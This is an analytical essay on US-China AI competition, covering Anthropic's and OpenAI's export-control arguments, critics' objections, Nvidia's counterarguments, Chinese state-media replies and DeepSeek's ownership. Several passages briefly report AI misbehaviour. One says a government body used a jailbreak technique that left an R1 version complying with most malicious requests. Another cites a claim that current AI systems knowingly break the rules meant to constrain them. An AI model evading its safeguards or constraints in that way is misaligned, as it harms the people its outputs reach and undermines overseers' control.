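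A lead can also be useful even if no one slows down AI development. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead gives defenders time to fix such flaws before a hostile government has a similar model, so even six months is quite valuable.

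The safety argument hardly depends on China's intentions, unlike the argument about military dominance. It assumes only that China would keep developing AI while the United States paused, and that no enforceable agreement could prevent this.

### The requests of March and April 2025

In its March 6 submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) turned the argument into four detailed administrative requests. The stated aim of its chapter on chips was to widen the lead and make it durable, and the chapter did not mention using the lead for safety.

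- Control the H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell in China. Amodei had urged the same ban on ChinaTalk.
- Lower the threshold under which buyers in Tier II countries, the middle group in the diffusion rule, could order chips without a license. The rule set it at 1,700 H100s, or roughly $40 million worth, and such orders did not count against a country's cap.
- Require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
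- Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

None of these requests depends on a claim about Chinese intentions, except that Chinese companies want the chips. The request to lower the threshold is the easiest to check. Smugglers who kept each order just under 1,700 chips would need about 30 orders to collect the 50,000 that DeepSeek supposedly had, which a few shell companies could manage, but almost 600 to collect a million. A lower threshold would therefore do more to stop another DeepSeek than to stop the giant clusters that worried Amodei in January. Anthropic proposed letting the interagency committee that reviews buyers choose the new figure.

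Anthropic repeated most of this in its April 30 comments on the diffusion rule, which it summarized in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It wanted smugglers to face more scrutiny, and described some who hid processors in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. But it also wanted to let Tier II countries with secure data centers buy more chips through government agreements. OpenAI had proposed removing the country caps altogether.

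It also predicted that by 2027 countries stuck with older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. This was based on computing power doubling every two years while China's stayed the same. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes a little over six and a half years to open, so the figure fits a China limited to chips from about 2020. But Nvidia had legally sold China better chips in 2023 and 2024, and smugglers had brought in even better ones, so the tenfold figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

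Under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work", Anthropic reported that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for similar results and called chip restrictions their main constraint. The argument treats DeepSeek's success as a reason for controls and its difficulties as proof that they work. These points are compatible, since a team that does well with 50,000 chips would presumably do better with a million. Neither point shows how large the effect of controls has been, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. Chhabra later asked where the competition would stand without controls, and thought China might well be in the lead.

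The government granted the request on the H20 in April 2025 but reversed itself in July, when officials confirmed that they would license sales to China. It announced the end of the diffusion rule two weeks after Anthropic asked it to strengthen the rule.

### "Run-the-table dominance"

Anthropic made Chinese intentions central to its case in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on December 2, 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) testified that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the technologies and supply chains that matter most, not coexistence with the United States or a division of labor.

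As evidence, he pointed to "dual circulation", an economic strategy that he described, without citing a source, as making China independent of the world and the world dependent on China. He quoted Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 on China's shortage of "key core technologies" and the need to "firmly seize the initiative". He also quoted John Garnaut, a former Australian official who had argued in 2017 that Xi's project of ideological control does not stop at China's borders.

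Xi's remarks are the best of this evidence because they are recent, official and about AI. They show that he knows China is behind and wants it to catch up, and perhaps to lead, but not that he wants to leave nothing for anyone else. A government that feared being cut off from foreign chips would also try to make its own, and Washington had been cutting China off since 2022. A wish for dominance is not strong evidence of such an aim on its own either, since Chhabra introduced his recommendations as ways "to maintain and extend American dominance in AI".

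The recommendations would hold even if China's aims fell far short of dominance. Chhabra asked senators to keep Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, out of China, along with chips close to them in performance, such as the H200. He warned that allowing the sales would look in retrospect like the decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

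Chhabra emphasized the machines that make chips even more. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a country with a full set of machines can keep producing them for years. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. To preserve that gap, he wanted allied governments to match the American restrictions and end the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. He also faulted the Biden administration for moving too slowly, although he had coordinated its technology strategy toward China himself.

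His third request is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said in February. Amodei wanted American companies to rent their models to China for things like cancer drugs and cleaner energy but block questions about hydrogen bombs, so that China would get the benefits without the weapons. Chhabra told the senators that Anthropic barred access from China and, since September, from any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was. He suggested that Congress consider a similar restriction for the whole industry. His reason was the weak version of the claim about control, that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and work with the military and intelligence services. The reason is respectable, but it also applies to a Chinese laboratory developing cancer drugs, a use Amodei wanted to allow.

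Amodei's language was becoming sharper. At Davos on January 20, 2026, as the H200 sales were going ahead, he called them "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He repeated the comparison in a long essay that month, adding that it would be no consolation if Boeing made the missile casings.

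Amodei's comparison of selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea overlooks some differences. An H200 is a component with thousands of uses, not a finished weapon, and it does nothing until somebody builds a data center around it and trains a model. China has also had nuclear weapons since 1964 without using one. The comparison is fair only if the chips lead more or less directly to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for AI that would dominate military and economic power. He believes they do, but anyone who doubts it will find the comparison absurd, and anyone who agrees hardly needs it to be persuaded.

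### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes its fullest case in *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, which describes two futures. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in the export controls and deterred distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the second, it has done neither. Chinese models are a few months behind and spreading through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough, and Chinese military hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure.

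The two scenarios omit two other possibilities. The government might tighten all its restrictions and find China still close behind because its engineers had found better methods. Or it might do little and China might fall back anyway for lack of money and chips. On the first, Anthropic regards ingenuity as a multiplier of chips rather than a substitute for them, because finding better methods takes experiments, which require computing power. It also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the 2027 figure also supports the second possibility, since a rival in that position might stay behind without further action by Congress. Anthropic answers that Chinese labs stay close because they smuggle in American chips or use them over a network.

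Anthropic wrote that the party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" and pointed to tens of billions of dollars in state investment. It also listed ways the party already uses AI: censorship, surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, hacking of foreign companies and governments, and military procurement, including of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These uses are better evidence of the party's motives than the spending is, because many governments subsidize AI but few have built anything like the surveillance system in Xinjiang.

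Anthropic was less precise about control. It described Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the party, which combines a weaker claim, that Beijing can demand a model from a lab, with a stronger one, that Beijing runs the lab. Much of Anthropic's argument depends only on the weaker claim. For example, Anthropic wrote that the party would have had first access to Mythos Preview if a Chinese lab had built it first. This requires Beijing to be able to demand the model, but not to run the lab.

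The passage on safety is more careful than one might expect. Anthropic acknowledged that growing numbers of researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles worry about AI risks. It argued that practice had not caught up:

- As of 2025, 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, used a common technique for getting around safeguards on a later version of R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.
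- An outside assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests in those same fields far less often than American models did.

These are facts about conduct, and Anthropic did not present them as proof of what the party wants. But their connection to chips is uncertain. Jack Clark had already linked such conduct to chips in written answers published by U.S. Congress (2025). He contrasted American safeguards with DeepSeek's, and his first suggestion for spreading better norms was to strengthen export controls. Fewer chips would delay a careless developer in getting a dangerous model, but would not make the developer more careful and might leave it with less computing power for testing.

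Anthropic's main safety argument was that in a close race, American and Chinese developers alike would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. This repeats the ChinaTalk argument but omits the plan to give up part of the lead. In the good scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but no American lab uses it to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that it favored talks with Chinese experts on safety and expected them to go best when the United States was far ahead.

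The paper's reception was mixed. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a Chinese reply in Science and Technology Daily, criticized the company for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the American newsletter ChinAI, compared the paper's certainty to religious doctrine. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic still wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. On the podcast that summer, Chhabra described Anthropic's estimate of the gap as "pretty consistent", which does not quite match the claim that it was closing rapidly.

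### A coalition of democracies

Denying chips to China works badly if other countries sell it chips, and worse if they sell it the machines to make them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and withhold both from adversaries. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and share economic benefits such as faster approval of new drugs.

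The proposal's new element is an offer to let countries that are not natural allies join the coalition if they meet its standards, which include safeguards against using AI for repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. This fits Amodei's earlier comment to ChinaTalk that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path. The proposal would also require more of the United States than OpenAI's "democratic AI" does. For instance, Amodei wanted a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limits on the government's purchases of personal data.

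But Beijing seems unlikely to accept. It would have to give up methods the party relies on to govern, in exchange for chips it is trying to learn to make. In practice the coalition is an offer to countries such as India or the Gulf states, which could buy from either side.

To illustrate the stakes, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He had told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible, and Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 has a gap of one to two years. The comparison therefore describes a larger lead than the policy is meant to produce. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as he expects, a one-year lead may matter more than it does now, but he did not estimate how much more.

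### Does repression at home show a threat abroad?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he worried might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democracies and AI companies like his own, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He added that the Chinese people were the most likely victims.

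Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* responded to that admission by arguing that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to anyone else. It said the right question is whether a country is aggressive beyond its borders. By that measure it judged the United States to be much worse than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after September 11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

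The first half of this is correct, and it counts directly against Amodei's ranking. Many governments have brutalized their own citizens without attacking their neighbors, and democracies have invaded other countries. Facial recognition in Xinjiang is evidence of how Beijing would treat Uyghurs with better AI, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat Americans.

Amodei connects repression at home with domination abroad. He argues that autocrats have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and that those people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit at home, and the same drones and surveillance tools would work on foreigners. This shows that a repressive government with powerful AI would have the means to dominate others and would face fewer people inside the country who could stop it, but it does not show that the government would want to dominate others.

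Anthropic has to rely on evidence of China's behavior abroad for that, and it has some. Chhabra pointed to Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who placed malicious software in the critical infrastructure of the United States and its allies. *2028* refers to hacking of governments and the export of surveillance technology. This evidence bears directly on the threat, and would do so equally if China were a democracy. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it led with such evidence and kept Xinjiang for the separate, sound argument that Americans should not help to build a police state.

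The comparison with American wars is less effective against chip controls than Current Affairs supposed. An American official deciding whether to license a chip has to judge whether China might harm the United States or its allies, and a list of American invasions does not show whether it would. The comparison would matter more to a Brazilian or Indonesian official, whom Amodei is asking to trust a coalition led by Washington.

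The magazine's better point was the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which responds in kind. Chinese officials can read Amodei's essays, and when he warned in September 2026 of the danger of a Chinese lead, a Chinese expert quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". If such language makes Beijing race harder, it reduces the lead that the controls are supposed to create. Zvi Mowshowitz favors the controls but worries about this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

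Most of these objections do not apply to the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work, but that argument does not show which country should lead. A cautious Chinese government with a two-year lead could also spend six months of it on safety. To conclude that the United States should lead, Anthropic must add that American developers would be more careful or that the American government would use the technology better. Whether American developers would be more careful depends on whether their government actually makes them spend the time on safety.

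## The case that the companies misdescribe China

The critics of OpenAI and Anthropic agree on very little. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, believes that America is in an AI race with China and must win it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the race is largely a fiction, and a dangerous one. Scholars of internet policy object to bans on Chinese products, advocates of global rules object to excluding China from those rules, and commentators in China's state media object to nearly everything Anthropic has asked for. Some of these critics dispute what the companies say about China, while others more or less accept it but reject the policies the companies propose.

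### Is China in the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They argue that American companies are the ones racing to build AGI, and that these companies use the supposed threat of a Chinese rival to fend off regulation. They accept that the two countries compete in AI but deny that Beijing has made AGI a national goal.

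Much of the evidence appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, so the article is hardly an attack by a rival. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, lift the economy and cope with demographic change. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would have to. Chinese labs also have far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo likewise said that AGI interests some people in China but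 does not drive party policy.

The point about computing power is the best of these, because a government can leave a goal out of a published plan but would have trouble hiding the data centers needed to pursue it.

The critics also point to a claim about China that seems to have been false. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Eight years on, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project.

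Amodei's claims are harder to check. In a September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Stefan Bauschard called this "more asserted than demonstrated" in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and argued that a country with a better model would still have to mine minerals, build drones and move them to a battlefield.

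China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Because China already has the factories, it may need only the AI model. Amodei made roughly this argument in January 2025, when he considered Chinese AI in combination with the country's industrial base.

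Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. But Amodei's passage covers both cases. Its least convincing part is the phrase "carefully preventing". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites evidence, including reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, that current AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

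### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could come true. If Washington announces a contest for dominance, Chinese officials may decide they should compete, and Chinese advocates of caution would then lose the argument. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A Cambridge essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, goes further and says the framing's power comes more from its ability to fulfill itself than from its accuracy.

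The direct evidence for this mechanism is thin. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is only one remark, and if Chinese leaders did change course, it would be difficult to show that American rhetoric was the reason, because Washington had also cut off their supply of chips.

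The effect is easier to see inside the United States. At the May 2025 Senate hearing where Altman testified, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in AI, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes them both and argues that such framing has led to a "deregulation sacrifice" at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to benefit.

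Calling the race a fiction is in some tension with warning that talk of it will be self-fulfilling. The race can be fictional at first and real later, but the more real it has become, the less it helps an official in 2026 to learn that it began as a fiction.

The companies have good replies. Lehane wrote that the party was determined to overtake America by 2030, not that China was racing to AGI. The Chinese government's 2017 plan does set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by that year. Being "a world leader" is not quite the same as being ahead of America, but it is much closer to Lehane's claim than to the critics' picture of a country with other priorities. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, and China is certainly competing in that race.

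Amodei's argument also does not require Beijing to want AGI today. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and the government can take an interest if one of them succeeds.

The strongest reply to the critics is that China may be holding back because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. If China is staying out of the race because it lacks the resources to enter, its restraint is an argument for export controls. The critics need evidence that Beijing would hold back even with plenty of chips, and they have a little. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the AI+ plan closely matches how the party saw the technology six years earlier, before the controls began.

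### Huawei, TikTok, DeepSeek

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars at Georgia Tech, read OpenAI's March 2025 submission as a request to ban a competitor. The group recognized the argument from earlier disputes over Huawei's network equipment and then the video app TikTok. In both, Americans cited a Chinese law that obliges companies to help the state, and treated a popular product as a threat because its maker was Chinese.

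The scholars' main factual premise is that no major breach of American national security attributed to China has relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. They also accuse OpenAI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's downloadable model and its app. They state flatly that DeepSeek is neither state-subsidized nor state-controlled, but they give no more evidence for this than OpenAI gave for the opposite.

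The group calls OpenAI's program "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it uses trade policy to strengthen the state and favored companies. OpenAI's first principle of democratic AI is a free market, but its proposals would keep Chinese models out of that market and stop Americans from selling to Chinese customers. The group concluded that "alignment with democratic values" means "using our product". It also saw no natural limit to this reasoning, which would cover home routers, laptops, cars and thousands of phone apps.

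This account of OpenAI's wording is hard to fault, but the historical pattern is less clear. Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson gained the most commercially from the campaign against Huawei's network equipment, because no American company made a comparable range. Something other than protectionism motivated that campaign, probably a sincere worry about security.

OpenAI could also answer that past breaches are a poor guide to future sabotage, because a government with hidden access to a foreign power grid would save it for a war. The Volt Typhoon intrusions, which Chhabra cited to the Senate, suggest that Beijing wants such access. But those hackers did not need Chinese equipment to get it, which supports the scholars' point that a ban on Chinese products would still leave systems open to intrusion. The slippery slope is easier to avoid, because a government can ban a product from power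 stations and still allow it on people's phones. OpenAI's warning about critical infrastructure fits that approach, but its proposed ban for data centers in allied countries, read broadly, does not.

The charge of protectionism fits Anthropic less well. It mainly asked the government to stop American companies from exporting chips, which is an unusual way to protect American industry. But depriving a rival of chips can help a company as much as a tariff would.

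### Rules that include China

Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, admires Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models but criticizes the international half of the plan. A biological weapon designed with an AI model's help, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people whether or not their government had joined the coalition. Ryan argues that rules for such risks need verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group of democracies would struggle to get either. Verification means seeing inside the countries where the danger is, and legitimacy means that those who must obey the rules had some part in writing them.

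Ryan's evidence is the nuclear precedent, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system covered rivals as well as friends. He wants a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability, and eventually a body, independent of any single coalition, with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

Unlike most of the critics' arguments, this one would hold even if everything Anthropic says about Beijing were true, since countries signed arms agreements with the Soviet Union without trusting it.

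In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo had made a related case. He argued that no safety rules could be globally acceptable without Chinese participation, which the chip controls were blocking. He recalled that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 of a US-China race that could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo also feared a war. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to reaching AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have.

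The Taiwan argument is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's. A government that doubts that AGI is near, or that it would settle much, is unlikely to start a war to prevent it. Triolo avoids this conflict by supposing that officials in Beijing know the American theory of a decisive advantage but haven't yet thought it through. In that case, American speeches about winning might lead them to take it seriously.

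One answer from Amodei's side is that AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Rendall and colleagues, who favor cooperation, concede that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Ryan makes a similar concession when he describes how talks on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He takes the collapse as a reason to start designing inspections early, but it could equally be a reason to want a lead in AI in case inspections fail.

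The second answer is that a coalition can form first and the rest of the world can join later. The nuclear precedent gives Amodei more support than Ryan acknowledges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and China did not join until 1992. But the treaty included the Soviet Union, America's main rival, from the start, whereas a coalition without China would include no comparable rival.

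### Nvidia's opposite conclusion

Huang acknowledges the rivalry with China. "They are an adversary. We want the United States to win," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. He argued from that premise for selling China more chips.

Huang first argues that China already has enough computing power to do the things Americans fear. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities Patel had brought up, on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity that is abundant in China. Chinese factories can't make the most advanced chips, but China has enough electricity to wire together more of the older ones. He pointed to Huawei's record year and said the company had shipped millions of chips. If he is right, the controls deny China nothing essential and give the Chinese market to Huawei.

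The second premise is that developers rarely leave a computing platform once they have built on it. By Huang's count, half the world's AI developers are in China. As long as they write for Nvidia's chips, their open models will run best on American hardware everywhere. If they switch to Huawei's, Chinese models and chips will spread together through the Middle East and poorer countries. To address the danger of misuse, Huang proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for.

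Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, made the case for controls. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of America's computing power. He argued that American labs therefore reach dangerous capabilities first, which gives defenders the head start that Anthropic values. More chips also make it possible to run more copies of a model, and a million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. He also doubted that selling chips would create lock-in, because China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built its own car and phone industries, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia.

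The two men were partly addressing different questions. Huang was talking about a threshold that China has already crossed, while Patel was arguing that every additional chip helps. Patel's approach is better for thinking about most of the dangers they discussed, because hacking and research both scale with computing power. Huang more or less conceded this when he said that the United States should always have more, and put its computing power at 100 times that of anywhere else, an even wider gap than the one Patel gave. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he also set out the principle that America should get the best chips first and in greater numbers, which makes little sense if extra chips confer no advantage.

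Smuggling is also a problem for his argument. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips had just turned up in a Shanghai data center. Buyers would be unlikely to smuggle them if Huawei's chips were good enough.

Huang's stronger argument is about the long run. He told House members that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). This is plausible, but it assumes that Beijing would let its developers remain dependent on American chips if Washington allowed it, an assumption Huang seldom defends. Xi's remarks to the Politburo about China's shortage of "key core technologies" suggest otherwise. If Beijing means to replace Nvidia anyway, sales would give China better chips in the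 meantime and keep it dependent on the US for only a few years.

Congress reacted with hostility, and not only over policy. Lawmakers were investigating whether an Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, had diverted chips to China, and asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. He also wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called him "very naive about the challenge we face from China".

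At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said the race would have a winner "regardless of how others view China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If he believed this, the companies' claims about Beijing's motives were not what persuaded him.

### Replies from China

The Global Times, a party newspaper, responded quickly to Amodei's September essay, and People's Daily republished the response. The newspaper counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three Chinese commentators, who made different arguments.

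Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, argued that Chinese open models are challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and appeal to developers. In Xiao's view, Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his commercial advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps out competitors. Liu added that the long-term risks deserve serious attention.

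These arguments concern why Amodei would make such claims, not whether the claims are true, and a company can profit from an accurate warning. The commentators have a stake too. China would gain from looser controls, and a scholar speaking to a party newspaper about an American critic of the party is not free to say that the critic has a point. That doesn't refute Xiao's account of the competition either, which many American investors would recognize.

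Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, made the objection that Anthropic most needs to answer. In the same essay, Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would take cooperation with China and calls for restrictions to slow China down, which Xiang called contradictory. Governments often apply pressure and negotiate at the same time, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But Amodei wrote that his measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". Chinese officials would read that as an invitation to cooperate on condition that they stay behind during that window. Anthropic expects a large lead to make Beijing more willing to talk, but it has not explained what Beijing would gain by agreeing.

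### The disputed questions of fact

1. Does the Chinese state control or subsidize DeepSeek? OpenAI said both, and the Internet Governance Project says neither.
2. Do the copying of American models and the hacking of American networks show what Beijing intends, or only what particular companies and agencies have done?
3. Are Chinese developers and regulators indifferent to safety, or, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe, taking "meaningful steps"?
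4. Does Beijing aim to dominate AI, and would Chinese labs race on if American ones slowed down?
5. Do US state laws on AI burden American developers more than Chinese ones?
6. How closely do the companies' claims follow their commercial interests, and have those claims changed policy?

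## Is DeepSeek controlled or subsidized by the Chinese state?

OpenAI's submission of March 2025 made five separate claims about DeepSeek in two sentences:

- The Chinese state subsidizes DeepSeek.
- The state controls it.
- Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data.
- DeepSeek uses that data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use".
- The party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

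Lehane gave no source for any of these claims and did not name a Chinese law. The Internet Governance Project was just as brief when it denied the first two claims. Most of the useful evidence came out later, and some of it concerns events after March 2025, so a claim can be better supported now than when OpenAI made it.

### Who has paid for DeepSeek

Until 2026, DeepSeek's known funding came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded and heads. Liang also founded DeepSeek and owns most of the partnership that held it. In its April 2025 report, the House Select Committee put High-Flyer's initial investment at $420 million or more, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. High-Flyer also let DeepSeek use a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The committee, one of DeepSeek's harshest critics in Washington,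 described the two companies as "an integrated ecosystem under Liang's control".

There is little evidence of subsidies from that period. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) reports that both companies were in a heavily subsidized technology zone in Hangzhou, but it identifies no payment to DeepSeek. High-Flyer also has official status as a high-tech enterprise, which lowers its tax rate, but so do hundreds of thousands of other Chinese firms. The state had probably helped DeepSeek a little, but governments nearly everywhere help technology companies, and OpenAI's own submission asked the US government for tax credits and loans.

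DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself. Many had expected the Big Fund, a state investment fund for the chip industry, to lead the round instead. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholders through Chinese corporate filings, found that in early August Liang held 81.6% of the operating company and the state held 0.28%, through a national AI fund.

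State-owned companies joined a much larger round that autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" were among the investors. Registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and an arm of Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money. The investors' shared vehicle owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so each of the two indirectly owns about 1.3%. If Liang neither bought nor sold shares, his stake fell to about 67%.

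These investments do not look like subsidies. The state companies invested alongside private ones such as Tencent, at a valuation of about $92 billion, and demand was so strong that DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, so they could include a hidden favor. In March 2025, there was very little evidence for calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized." The state has since supplied a small part of its capital, apparently on commercial terms.

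### Who makes the decisions

Liang's shares give him formal control. According to WireScreen, the commercial investors in the June round reportedly accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. That left the national AI fund as the only outside shareholder with a vote.

A 0.28% voting stake is too small to outvote Liang, but Chinese state funds have gained board seats with small stakes before, when they bought about 1% of subsidiaries of ByteDance and Weibo. WireScreen reported a voting stake in DeepSeek but no board seat, and did not say what rights the autumn investors received.

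Liang also met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, the month after Li toured the Hangzhou technology zone, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons*. The meeting shows that the government was interested in DeepSeek, but it doesn't establish state control. Altman stood beside Trump at the White House that month to announce a data-center venture, and few people concluded that the US government controlled OpenAI.

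The travel limits are better evidence of state power over the company. Since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed Beijing's permission, even for short trips. That month China introduced general rules that allow exit bans on people who endanger its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

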